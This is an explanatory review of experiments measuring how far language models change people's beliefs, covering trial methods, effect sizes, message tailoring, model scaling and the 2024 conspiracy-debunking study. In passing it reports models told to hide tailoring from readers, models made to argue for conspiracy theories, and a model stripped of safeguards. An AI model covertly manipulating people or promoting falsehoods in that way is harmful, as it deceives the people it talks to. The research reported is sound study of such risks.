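# Academic experiments on how persuasive language models are, and how they compare with AI developers' own tests

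## How a persuasion experiment with a commercial language model works

A persuasion experiment measures whether a message or a conversation changes what people believe. Since 2023, social scientists have run many such experiments with the language models behind products like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, mostly as ordinary paying customers. In the best-known one, from 2024, a model talked believers out of conspiracy theories. Other teams have set models against human debaters, or had models argue about politics with tens of thousands of people. The models' developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also test how persuasive they are, and have access to models and records that outsiders never see. Any comparison of the academic and company tests, in rigor or in influence, depends on details of method, most of which appear in the simplest version of the experiment.

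### The model, the API and the system prompt

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word in a text is. It writes a reply by choosing a word, adding it to the text and computing again. Its developer trains it on a very large body of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, a stage called post-training. Training produces a huge set of numbers called weights. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run or retrain the model. Most leading commercial models are closed, which means that the company keeps the weights on its own servers and customers can only send text and get text back.

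Researchers access the model through the company's API (application programming interface), which lets a program use the model without the chat app. The researcher's program sends text and the name of a model to the company's server, which returns a reply. The company charges by the amount of text.

A request can open with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the person chatting does not see. Researchers use it to turn a general-purpose model into a persuader. For the conspiracy trial in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) instructed OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to "very effectively persuade" each participant to give up a particular belief. The version of the prompt on the trial's public website, which Dollman (2025) reprints in *Debunkbot Analysis*, is a single paragraph. It contains the belief to argue against, the participant's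 rating of that belief and an instruction to use simple language, but it prescribes no tactics.

### From recruitment to debriefing

Research teams can recruit participants quickly through firms such as Prolific and CloudResearch, which keep pools of people who take surveys for money. In January 2024, 1,190 Americans started the first conspiracy study within four days. Participants read a consent form and answer an open question in a few sentences. The question screens out bots and people who won't write, because the study consists of a written conversation.

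Participants then give their first rating, marking how much they believe or agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. In the conspiracy trial, 0 meant "definitely false", 50 "uncertain" and 100 "definitely true". The statement may be a fixed political claim or a model's one-sentence summary of a belief the participant has described freely. The scale is imprecise. Dollman points out that the slider on the trial's website starts at 50, so a visitor who clicks through without touching it gives the same rating as one who is sincerely uncertain.

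The survey software then randomly splits the sample into a treatment group, which talks with the persuasive model, and a control group, which does something else. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics and every other trait, so a later difference between them must come from the treatment or from chance. The control group's task determines what the comparison measures. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had their control group chat with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs, which isolates the effect of the argument from the effect of chatting with a model for eight minutes. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) mostly used an unrelated video, so their comparison measures the effect of the whole chat. A few experiments have no neutral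 group. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told a model to argue for a conspiracy theory with some people and against it with others. They left out the neutral chat because it had changed almost nobody's beliefs in earlier work.

The conversation takes place in a chat window inside the survey. Each time the participant presses "send", a short script passes the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message to the API, so that the model's reply can take account of the whole exchange. The script then displays the reply. Three rounds took 8.4 minutes on average in the conspiracy trial. Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann (2025), in *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat*, offer a ready-made chat window and show step by step how to rebuild the conspiracy trial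 with it. They worry that results are harder to compare when each lab builds its own window, and that slow replies frustrate participants, some of whom leave.

After the chat, participants rate the same statement again. Some drop out before then, and if a pushy model drives away the people it annoys, those who remain in the treatment group no longer match the control group. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a British study with 76,977 participants, lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of people after assignment. There was some sign that losses differed between conditions, but the main results held when the researchers reran the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind.

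Some teams invite participants back to see how much of the change is left. The conspiracy trial did this after ten days and again after two months, and the British study did it after one month. The last step is debriefing, in which the researchers explain what the study was about. If the model has argued for something false, debriefing also has to correct the falsehood. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues gave misled participants a second conversation in which the model corrected its own false claims. Even with debriefing, ethical limits and cost keep some topics out of human experiments, as the nonprofit FAR.AI notes in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*.

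### One result, three numbers

In a hypothetical study of 1,000 people who believe the moon landings were staged, half talk to a persuasive model and the other half talk about pets.

| Group | Average first rating | Average second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment (500 people) | 80 | 64 |
| Control (500 people) | 80 | 80 |

The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes, here 80 − 64 = 16 percentage points. A percentage point (pp) is one unit on the 0–100 scale.

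Relative change divides the shift by the starting value: 16 / 80 = 20%.

Cohen's d divides the treatment effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings vary around their average. If the standard deviation is 20 points, d = 16 / 20 = 0.8. Researchers use d to compare studies with different scales. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

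One newspaper can therefore write that a chatbot moved believers 16 points on a 100-point scale, another that it cut belief by a fifth, and a third that it had a large effect. All three are correct, but they omit that the average participant is still at 64, on the believing side. Readers may also take "cut belief by a fifth" to mean that one believer in five gave up the theory. That can't be determined from the average, which would be 64 whether everyone had dropped 16 points or 100 of the 500 had dropped from 80 to 0 and the rest had not moved.

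The same shift in points can also give a different percentage reduction and a different d when the sample changes. If people start at 40 and end at 24, the shift is still 16 points but the reduction is 40%. If their ratings vary less, with a standard deviation of 10, the same 16 points give a d of 1.6. In the second study of the 2024 conspiracy trial, for example, belief fell by 12.3 points more than in the control group, with a 19% reduction and a d of 0.79. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues later measured a similar before-and-after fall of 12.1 points, but reported a 22% reduction and a d of 1.06 (with a small-sample correction). Their participants had picked theories they were unsure about, so first ratings averaged only 55, and the reported figures imply a standard deviation of about 11 points.

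Another way to measure persuasion is to count how many people support a policy. Chen and colleagues converted a five-point agreement scale into a yes or no, so their effect of 0.203 for an immigration policy means that about 20 more people in every 100 ended up supporting it. This measure counts a move from neutral to mild support but not a move from strong to mild opposition, so the result is not equivalent to a 20-point shift on a 0–100 scale.

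Every estimate is also uncertain because chance decides who lands in which group, and researchers usually report that uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the study many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The invented study's estimate is 16 points, with an interval from roughly 13.5 to 18.5. With 50 people per group instead of 500, the interval would widen to about 8 to 24.

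None of this protects against a researcher who tries several outcomes and reports only the best one. The usual safeguard is preregistration, in which the team publishes its hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. All the experiments described so far used it to some degree. For instance, Chen and colleagues preregistered their yes-or-no coding, and Costello, Pennycook and Rand preregistered their target sample and their reasons for excluding people. A team can still run analyses it thinks of later, but it should say that they weren't preregistered.

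### What public access gives and withholds

Researchers can do much of this work through an API account. They can write any system prompt and change it at random from one participant to the next, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with eight persuasion strategies. Switching models requires changing little more than a name in the request, so Chen and colleagues could run seven models from four companies through the same survey. Using the API is cheap compared with hiring trained human persuaders, and nobody at the company has to approve the study design. OpenAI has also let customers train its models further through the API. Hackenburg and colleagues used this to make a version of GPT-4o that predicted which of several draft replies would shift a participant's view most. OpenAI will accept no new training jobs of this kind from 6 January 2027.

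University researchers cannot examine or control much of a commercial model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (sending text and reading the output), grey-box access (a limited view of the model's internals) and white-box access (full access, including the ability to retrain the model). A university team with an API account has less access than an invited black-box evaluator, because it can test the model only after release and with its safeguards switched on. Developers can also test versions that do not refuse requests.

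How much refusals affect an experiment depends on the topic. On the minimum wage and student tuition fees, the models in Chen and colleagues' first study followed instructions in every conversation. But when Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it almost entirely refused. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models declined nearly all requests to persuade people on extreme topics such as radicalization, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all of them. A refusal helps show what the public can get from a model, but not how persuasive the model would be if it tried. In one study, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues avoided this problem by using a version of GPT-4o with virtually all safeguards removed, but few social scientists have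 the means to do that.

Outside researchers also lack the developer's usage records. They see only their own participants' conversations, so they cannot count how often ordinary users ask for persuasion or receive it without asking.

Without the weights, it is also hard to say why a model persuades. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) note in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that a commercial system may combine the language model with filters and other undocumented parts, and that outsiders cannot separate their effects. The British study had a similar problem. GPT-4o as of August 2024 moved opinions by 8.6 points, and the March 2025 version moved them by 11.8. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training, the details of which OpenAI does not disclose. A paper that reports only "GPT-4o" has therefore not fully identified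 the model it tested.

Developers later retire the models used in these experiments. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, both GPT-4 Turbo versions used in the conspiracy trial went offline on 26 March 2026. GPT-4.5, one of the strongest persuaders in the British study, went offline on 14 July 2025, two months after data collection ended. GPT-5, which Chen and colleagues tested in November 2025, is due to go offline on 11 December 2026. Once a model is offline, other researchers can still check the published data and repeat the procedure with a newer model, but they can't repeat the original experiment. Frequent releases can cause problems even before then, as when new models came out so soon after Chen and colleagues launched their first study that they ran a second one to include them.

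### Who the outside researchers are

"Outside" here means outside the companies that build the models. Most of the researchers work at universities, including MIT, Cornell, Yale, Oxford and Stanford. Others work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that led the British study together with several universities. Gausen reports in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that nearly 100,000 people have taken part in the institute team's studies. Unlike most outside researchers, the institute can sometimes test a model before release, though Charnock and colleagues note that it had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. FAR.AI, which is neither a university nor a government body, ran the 2026 conspiracy experiments with all three researchers behind the 2024 trial.

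These groups overlap a good deal. David Rand, for example, worked on the 2024 trial, the British study and the FAR.AI collaboration, so agreement among the three is weaker confirmation than agreement among unconnected groups would be. That makes the work of Chen, Kalla and Le at Yale useful. Their first study used the British study's most successful prompt, which tells the model to rely on facts and evidence, and found no overall advantage for it.

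Research on persuasion needs to establish how far a conversation with a model changes people's views, and whether it changes them more than a written message, a campaign advertisement or a human opponent would. It also needs to measure how much of the change remains after a month or two, and to test whether a model can argue people into a false belief as easily as out of one. It is also unclear whether people would sit through such a conversation without being paid, and whether those whose ratings shift go on to act differently. For the developers' tests, the question is whether better access has produced better measurements. For both bodies of work, it is whether companies or governments have changed anything in response.

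## Experiments in which people read a message written by a model

In the simplest persuasion experiments, participants read a single text and then rate their agreement with a statement. Some read a text by a language model and others read one by a human writer, while a control group reads something irrelevant or nothing at all. Researchers call these texts static messages because the reader cannot reply to them. Most of these experiments took place between 2021 and 2024, with models that their developers have since replaced several times, so the effect sizes apply to models from that period. Anthropic used the same format for its own persuasion study in 2024.

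### Model-written and human-written texts

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues ran one of the earliest of these experiments in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, and reported it in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert propaganda campaigns from Iran or Russia, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 write three new versions of each. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style.

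The 8,221 American participants read articles on two of the six subjects, some of them original propaganda and some written by GPT-3. As a control, they rated the main claim on each of the other four subjects without reading an article. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. On average, 24.4% of people agreed with a claim when they had read nothing about it, 43.5% after reading an article by GPT-3 and 47.4% after reading the original propaganda.

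With a little human help, GPT-3's articles were about as persuasive as the original propaganda. Two of its 18 articles never made the intended claim, and when Goldstein and colleagues excluded them, agreement rose to 45.6%, statistically indistinguishable from the originals. Better-written prompts had a similar effect. When they combined better prompts with the best of the three articles on each subject, agreement reached 52.7%, above the original propaganda. That last figure overstates the model's persuasiveness, because they used the survey responses to identify the best articles. A propagandist has to choose before publication, and some of the selected articles probably scored highest by luck.

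*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 participants in all. For the first, in late 2022, GPT-3 wrote 50 messages of about 200 words in favor of a smoking ban in public places. People recruited online wrote another 50, with a $100 bonus for the most persuasive. Participants rated their support for the ban from 0 to 100 before and after reading. Compared with a neutral text, such as one on the history of skiing, GPT-3's messages raised support by 3.6 points and the human messages by 3.4. In the second experiment, on an assault weapons ban, GPT-3.5's messages raised support by 1.8 points and the human messages by 2.4. Neither difference between model and human was statistically significant. The third experiment, which had no human writers, found an effect of about 3 points across four policies, including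 a carbon tax.

In a fairer test of human selection, Bai and colleagues asked 300 people per experiment to read five of the model's messages and pick the one they expected to work best. Participants made their picks before any reader had responded to the messages. The chosen messages moved support 0.9 points more than randomly drawn ones, a difference just short of statistical significance.

The sixfold difference between the two projects' results probably comes from their topics and measures rather than a change in GPT-3. Few Americans have a settled view on Saudi funding for a border wall, so an article that asserts it may be their only information about it, whereas most have heard the arguments about guns many times. Goldstein and colleagues also counted how many people agreed with a claim, while Bai and colleagues measured the average change in people's views.

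Both teams compared the model with fairly weak human opponents. The original propaganda contained typos and grammatical errors, and the writers in Bai and colleagues' experiments were laypeople. Even so, studies have usually found models and humans about equally persuasive. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, including these two, with 17,422 participants in total. It found an average difference between models and humans of g = 0.02 (Cohen's d corrected for small samples), which is practically zero. But results varied widely, and the analysis combined static messages with conversations and GPT-3 with much newer models. Its search for studies ended in May 2025. Later models have been more persuasive than both laypeople and experts, at least in live conversation (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based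 dialogue*, 2026).

### How persuasion grows with model size

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested whether larger models are more persuasive in an experiment with 25,982 Americans in the spring of 2024. They used 22 open models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters (weights). They gave all of these the same post-training, on 10,000 examples of following instructions, so that differences in post-training would not be mistaken for effects of size. They also tested GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are secret, and assumed that each had 300 billion parameters.

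Every model wrote three messages on each of ten political issues, such as abolishing the electoral college. Participants read one message, or none, and rated their agreement. The relation between size and persuasion was roughly

effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(N / N₀)

where the effect is in percentage points, N is the number of parameters, N₀ is the size of an average model in the sample (about 38 billion) and ln is the natural logarithm. An average-sized model therefore moved readers by 5.77 points. Doubling the size adds 1.26 × ln 2, or about 0.9 points, and multiplying it by ten adds about 2.9.

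Returns flatten as models grow, since going from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds 2.9 points, but the next 2.9 points take another 630 billion parameters. In direct comparisons, neither commercial model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. No model significantly beat the human benchmark, ten messages that had proved persuasive in earlier research.

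A curve that levels off toward a ceiling fitted the data slightly better than the logarithmic formula above, which keeps rising slowly forever. The curve with a ceiling predicts a gain of only 1.25 points from a model with 300 billion parameters to one with 30 trillion, while the logarithmic formula predicts 5.8. The experiment can't really settle which is right, since no model of known size had more than 72 billion parameters.

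Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to explain why larger models did better. They scored every message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the side it was assigned. Models that often failed at these basics persuaded nobody, and once the analysis took the scores into account, size no longer made a significant difference. The two commercial models already had perfect scores, so they could not improve on this measure. This analysis was exploratory, and some unmeasured quality that goes along with writing coherently could explain the result. The team's 2024 preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, predicted that larger models would not be much more persuasive, but the published article says only that they may not be.

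This experiment held post-training constant, so it could not show the effect of post-training that later work found. In the British study, which used conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that ten times the training compute added 1.59 points. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers attributed to post-training, was more than twice as large, at 3.5 points in a head-to-head comparison. A small gain from model size is therefore weak reassurance about future models, because developers can make them more persuasive without making them larger.

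### Messages fitted to the reader

A model can also write a different message for every reader, which would be far too expensive for a human campaign. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested this with GPT-4 in July 2023 in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Their 8,587 American participants first reported ten facts about themselves, including age, religion and party. For most participants, the survey software put between one and nine of these facts into a prompt, and GPT-4 wrote an argument of about 200 words during the survey. The system prompt instructed GPT-4 not to let readers notice the tailoring. Other participants got a generic message or one tailored to the wrong facts, and a tenth of all participants got no message.

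Compared with no message, the generic message moved agreement by 6.20 points, the correctly tailored one by 4.83 and the wrongly tailored one by 3.12. The difference between the first two was not significant. Its p-value implies a 95% interval from about 3.6 points in favor of the generic message to 0.8 points in favor of tailoring, so a large benefit from tailoring is unlikely. Giving GPT-4 more facts did not help either. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the model may be inaccurate about what particular groups believe, or may reduce them to stereotypes that put readers off. They tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and thought other setups might do better.

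Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reached a more positive conclusion with older models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In seven experiments with 1,788 participants, they had the models tailor texts to personality, moral values and similar traits. For example, they asked for an iPhone ad aimed at someone "extraverted and enthusiastic", and extraverts tended to prefer it. Of 33 such effects, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

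Teeny and Matz argued that ten demographic facts were too crude, and that psychological traits would have worked better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that demographic facts are what political campaigns actually have. They also pointed out that they had measured attitude change directly, unlike several of the studies cited against them.

Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive they found a text, or how much they would pay for a product. When each participant saw only one version of an ad or political speech, people rated the tailored versions higher but were not willing to pay significantly more. In the last experiment, people said they would spend $117 more on a weekend in Rome after seeing a tailored ad, but tailored sneaker ads had no significant effect. People may well like a message that suits their personality without finding it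 more convincing. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored political messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

### What people call persuasive and what they do

Ratings of persuasiveness are common because they are easy to collect. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) used them in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* for political ads matched to readers' personalities. But a rating is only a person's opinion of a text, so an experiment needs a separate measurement to show that the text changed anything. Hölbling and colleagues warn that ratings may overestimate persuasion, partly because participants give answers they think will look good. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a charity chatbot's style changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently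 change donations.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured both ratings and behavior. GPT-4.5 and human writers wrote appeals for six cancer research charities, in the style of posts on X and no longer than 280 characters. The posts were either generic, tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to someone quite different from the reader. Each participant read six posts, one of each type from the model and one of each type from a human, without knowing who had written them. Participants then divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities, and the researchers passed on the donations.

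In the first study, 16 students trained in behavioral science wrote the human posts. For the second, Caffier and colleagues paid 164 American laypeople to write posts tailored to people like themselves, and promised the ten most successful writers $10 each.

| | Model's posts | Human posts |
|---|---|---|
| **Study 1 (658 participants)** | | |
| Average share of bonus given per post | 14.2% | 12.7% |
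| Rated persuasiveness (1–7) | 5.09 | 4.84 |
| **Study 2 (642 participants)** | | |
| Average share of bonus given per post | 13.3% | 10.5% |
| Rated persuasiveness (1–7) | 4.81 | 4.46 |

The model did better on both measures in both studies, and all four differences were statistically significant. But the differences in donations were only about 0.15 cents per post in the first study and 0.28 cents in the second. Who wrote the post accounted for roughly 0.2% of the variation in donations, compared with about 2% of the variation in ratings. Across posts, the correlation between ratings and donations was 0.34 in the first study and 0.38 in the second, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

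In the second study, correctly tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, significantly more than the 11.1% for generic posts. But participants rated the model's tailored and generic posts almost identically, at 4.93 and 4.94.

Even the donations are a limited measure of behavior. The money came from the researchers, so giving it away cost participants less than a real donation would. The bonus was fixed, so anyone who gave more to one charity had less for the other five, and every group read appeals before choosing. The experiment therefore shows that the model's posts won a larger share of the money than competing human posts, but not whether they would increase total giving. Professional fundraisers might also have written stronger appeals than the students and laypeople did.

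### What a single message can test

The great advantage of a static message is that researchers control the text. They can fix its length, hide its author and show the same words to many people, so they can attribute any difference in response to the texts. They can also score the texts afterward, as Hackenburg and colleagues did to try to explain how persuasiveness varied with model size. In a conversation, each participant reads different text, which depends partly on what they wrote.

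The drawback of that control is that the model can't answer a reader's objections. A reader who doubts a statistic can't ask where it came from, and the model can't drop an argument that isn't working. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from letting people interact with the model, but the much larger British study found conversation more persuasive than a static message.

These experiments also measured people's views in the same survey in which they read the message, so they can't distinguish a lasting change of mind from one that fades by the next day. They don't measure the effect of repetition either. Goldstein and colleagues point out that a propagandist could use a model to show the same reader many differently worded articles with the same message. *Generative propaganda*, a 2025 study of a state-backed disinformation site, found that AI tools had already helped the site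 publish more articles on a wider range of subjects.

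## The 2024 experiment on talking people out of conspiracy theories

A written message can't answer a reader's doubts, which is a particular handicap with conspiracy theories because people believe the same theory for different reasons. One person who thinks there was a plot to kill John F. Kennedy may point to reports of a second gunman, while another may point to Lyndon Johnson's wish to become president. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested a language model that answered each believer's own reasons, and published the results in *Science* in September 2024.

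The paper made the journal's cover, according to Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024). In February 2026 it won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes the journal. By June, other papers had cited it 192 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. By then the authors had found errors in their published data. They corrected these in September 2026, so the effect sizes that made the paper famous predate the correction.

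### Why these beliefs were supposed to resist evidence

Many psychologists explained belief in conspiracy theories by the needs it serves. Believing one can give people a sense of control, certainty or security, make them feel special for knowing something that others don't, or mark them as members of a group. People with such motives have a reason to ignore counterevidence, so if this explanation is right, facts alone should do very little to change their minds.

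Earlier attempts at debunking seemed to support this. Costello, Pennycook and Rand cite a meta-analysis of 273 effects with a small average size (g = 0.16), and they found little evidence that debunking had worked on people who already believed a theory.

They suspected that the arguments had not been good enough. Committed believers often know far more about their theory than the skeptics they argue with, even if much of what they know is wrong. A standard rebuttal may also never mention the evidence that a particular person finds convincing. According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, effective debunking would need personalized arguments and a vast store of information. GPT-4 Turbo could supply both. If people's beliefs still didn't weaken, that would support the psychological account, but if they did, earlier attempts might have failed because their arguments were poor.

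### From a belief to a conversation

The researchers ran Study 1 in January 2024 and Study 2 in two waves that February and March. In Study 1, participants first rated 15 well-known theories, for instance that a film studio staged the moon landings or that members of the British royal family had Princess Diana killed. After an unrelated task, they described a conspiracy theory that they found "credible and compelling", then gave the evidence or events that had led them to it.

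Fixed lists miss most of the conspiracy theories in circulation. Letting people name their own theory avoids this problem but leaves no common statement for everyone to rate, so the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo condense each description into a one-sentence assertion during the survey. They instructed it not to call the claim a conspiracy theory, not to judge it, and to leave out the supporting evidence. Participants then rated the sentence and said whether it captured their view. In Study 2, 90.6% said it did.

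The analysis covered only people whose answer the model classified as a genuine conspiracy theory and who rated that theory at 50 or higher. In Study 1, 72.2% of those who completed the first set of questions qualified. This was more than earlier surveys would suggest, and the researchers worried that their list of 15 theories had suggested ideas to people. For Study 2 they dropped the list and asked whether people found any such theory compelling, instead of asking which one. They also disabled pasting to make it harder for participants to have a chatbot write their answers. The share who qualified fell to 64.6%. The Kennedy assassination was the subject of 12% of the theories in Study 1 and 17% in Study 2.

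The survey told all participants that they would be talking to an AI, and randomly assigned 60% of them to the treatment group. In that group, the program passed each person's written reasons to the model as if they were the first message in the chat, so the model's opening reply could address the evidence that person had cited. Three rounds of conversation followed. The model's replies had no length limit and often ran to hundreds of words, with headings and lists. The model had no internet access.

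The other 40% had one of the three neutral chats. In the one about cats and dogs, the researchers instructed the model to debate, so some of the control group also spent several minutes disagreeing with an AI. Belief did not differ significantly across the three topics, and the researchers treated them as one control group.

### How far belief fell

These are the main results as first published.

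| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average first rating, treatment group | 83.6 | 80.7 |
| Fall in belief, treatment group | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Fall in belief, control group | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Treatment effect, in points (95% interval) | 16.8 (13.8 to 19.7) | 12.3 (10.1 to 14.7) |
| Cohen's d | 1.15 | 0.79 |

Going by the percentages, the average person in the treatment group still leaned toward the theory, with a final belief rating of about 66 in Study 1 and 65 in Study 2.

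In Study 1, 27.4% of the treatment group ended up rating their theory below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The conversation therefore moved about one in four believers below the midpoint, and nearly three in four still rated their theory at 50 or above. The paper describes those who crossed the midpoint as having become "uncertain", and the Los Angeles Times (2024) repeated the word. The label is odd because a rating below 50 means that the person now thinks the theory is more likely false than true.

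The experiment included only believers. Some of them will have rated their theory unusually high on the day, and would have given a lower rating the second time anyway. The control group shows that this effect, called regression to the mean, was very small.

Second, first ratings that all lie between 50 and 100 can't vary much, which raises d. The Study 1 results imply a standard deviation of about 15 points. If it were 25, d would be 0.67 instead of 1.15. Comparing 1.15 with the 0.16 from earlier research is therefore misleading, because much of that research tested people who had not been chosen for their beliefs. The effect in points is a better guide than d.

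The way the researchers measured belief might also have inflated the change. Participants gave their first rating just after writing out their evidence, which could have affected how sure they felt. Some of the one-sentence summaries also included that evidence, despite the instructions. A participant could then lower the rating after conceding that a piece of evidence was wrong, while still believing the theory.

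Study 1 allows a partial check, because 303 participants had named a theory that was also on the list of 15. They had rated the list version before writing anything about it, and its wording was the same for everyone. Those ratings fell by 12.0 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, with an interval from 7.5 to 16.6. Most of the effect therefore remains on this stricter measure. In later experiments, reported in *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) also found that changing how they measured belief made little difference.

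A small supplementary study is weaker evidence than the main text suggests. The researchers recruited 901 people through Lucid, a firm whose participants mostly take commercial surveys and often pay little attention. Only 211 passed the attention checks, and 101 of those believed a conspiracy theory. Their average belief rating fell by 11.0 points after the conversation. The paper presents this as a replication, but everyone talked to the persuasive model. Without a control group, there is no way to tell how much of the fall was regression to the mean from first ratings that averaged 88.

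### Who changed their minds

The researchers sorted the theories by subject, and the treatment significantly reduced belief in 11 of the 12 groups large enough to analyze. The differences between groups were no larger than chance could explain. The effect was 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election and 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19, two subjects that divided many Americans.

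If conspiracy beliefs meet psychological needs, counterevidence should fail most clearly with people whose theory is very important to them. Participants in Study 2 rated how important their theory was to their understanding of the world, from 0 to 8, and those who gave higher ratings changed their belief less. Among those who gave the highest rating, the estimated reduction in belief was 5.8 points (interval 0.3 to 11.4). A separate machine-learning analysis, which estimated an effect for each participant from all their characteristics, gave a typical reduction of 9.7 points for this group.

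Costello, Pennycook and Rand stress that the effect was significant even there. A defender of the older account could reply that the effect shrank exactly where they would expect it to. Both points are correct, and the three researchers accept that needs and motives may still play some part.

The study is strong evidence against the claim that evidence can't move conspiracy believers at all, but most of its participants were not deeply committed. The average importance rating in the Study 2 treatment group was 3.4, between "slightly" and "moderately" important. Someone who finds the official story of the Kennedy assassination unconvincing and thinks about it now and then counts as a believer, as does someone who has lost friends over it. The researchers say they have not tested people who attend conspiracy events or belong to conspiracy groups. Everyone in the main studies had also signed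 up to take paid surveys.

Among the tenth of participants who scored highest on the list of 15 theories, endorsing nearly all of them, the conversation reduced belief in the chosen theory by 9.1 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 15.4.

Belief in the conspiracy theory also fell more among people with greater trust in generative AI or public institutions. In the machine-learning analysis, the estimated typical reduction was still 9.8 points among those with minimal trust in AI, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on participants treating the model as an authority.

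### Two months later

In the Study 1 follow-ups, participants rated the same sentence again. Average belief in the treatment group was almost the same as right after the conversation. The estimated changes were 0.6 points at ten days and 0.03 points at two months, and neither was statistically significant.

About 16% of participants did not return at ten days, and 32% did not return at two months. The researchers reran the analysis as if the missing 14% of participants had reverted to their original belief, and still found an effect of 12.7 points. If the 32% missing at two months had all reverted, about 11 of the original 16.8 points would remain, by simple arithmetic. That assumption is deliberately harsh, since those who dropped out had started with much the same beliefs as those who returned.

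Costello, Pennycook and Rand take the effect's durability as a sign that participants had thought the arguments through. Psychologists often distinguish this from persuasion by a speaker's tone or apparent status, which tends to wear off sooner.

The conversations also reduced belief in conspiracy theories that they hadn't covered. When participants rated the list of 15 theories again, the treatment group's average had fallen by 3.1 points and the control group's had risen by 1.6. The researchers left out any item that matched the participant's own theory. For theories that a participant had believed at the start, ratings fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 in the control group. A difference of 5.3 points remained after two months.

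This spillover could mean that people had become better at judging such claims, or just more doubtful in general. To test this, the researchers had included three real conspiracies in the list, including the tobacco industry's and MK Ultra, the CIA's program of mind-control experiments. Better judgment should have widened the gap between belief in the true items and belief in the false ones. The gap widened by 1.5 points more in the treatment group, but this difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), so the question remained open.

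All of these outcomes are self-reported. Participants who have just spent eight minutes arguing with the researchers' own program can guess which answer the researchers hope for, and may give it. The control group doesn't remove this problem, because nobody had argued with its members about their theory. The result after two months is some evidence against this explanation, since any pressure to please the researchers should have faded by then, although people who remembered their last answer could have repeated it. The 101-point scale is also less precise than it looks, since Dollman found that visitors' ratings on the project's public website bunched at 0, 50 and 100.

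Study 2 also measured how people intended to act. After the conversation, they intended more strongly than the control group to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory (by 0.39 standard deviations). They were also more willing to ignore or argue with people who believed it (0.42). Their interest in joining a protest in support of the theory fell slightly, but not significantly, and few had been interested to begin with.

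The researchers had also planned to measure behavior. In the second wave, they had GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory and asked whether the participant wanted to sign it. Many of the petitions supported the theory instead. A participant who thought the government was hiding aliens, for example, was offered a petition for more government transparency about aliens. The researchers had 670 crowd workers check the petitions, and a majority of raters judged only 199 out of 404 to oppose the theory. The team discarded the measure, which left the trial with no usable evidence on whether participants changed their behavior.

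### What the model told people

A model might win arguments by inventing evidence, so the researchers hired a professional fact-checker to examine all 128 factual claims in example conversations about 11 major types of conspiracy theory. The fact-checker rated 127 claims as true and one as misleading, and found no political bias in any of them.

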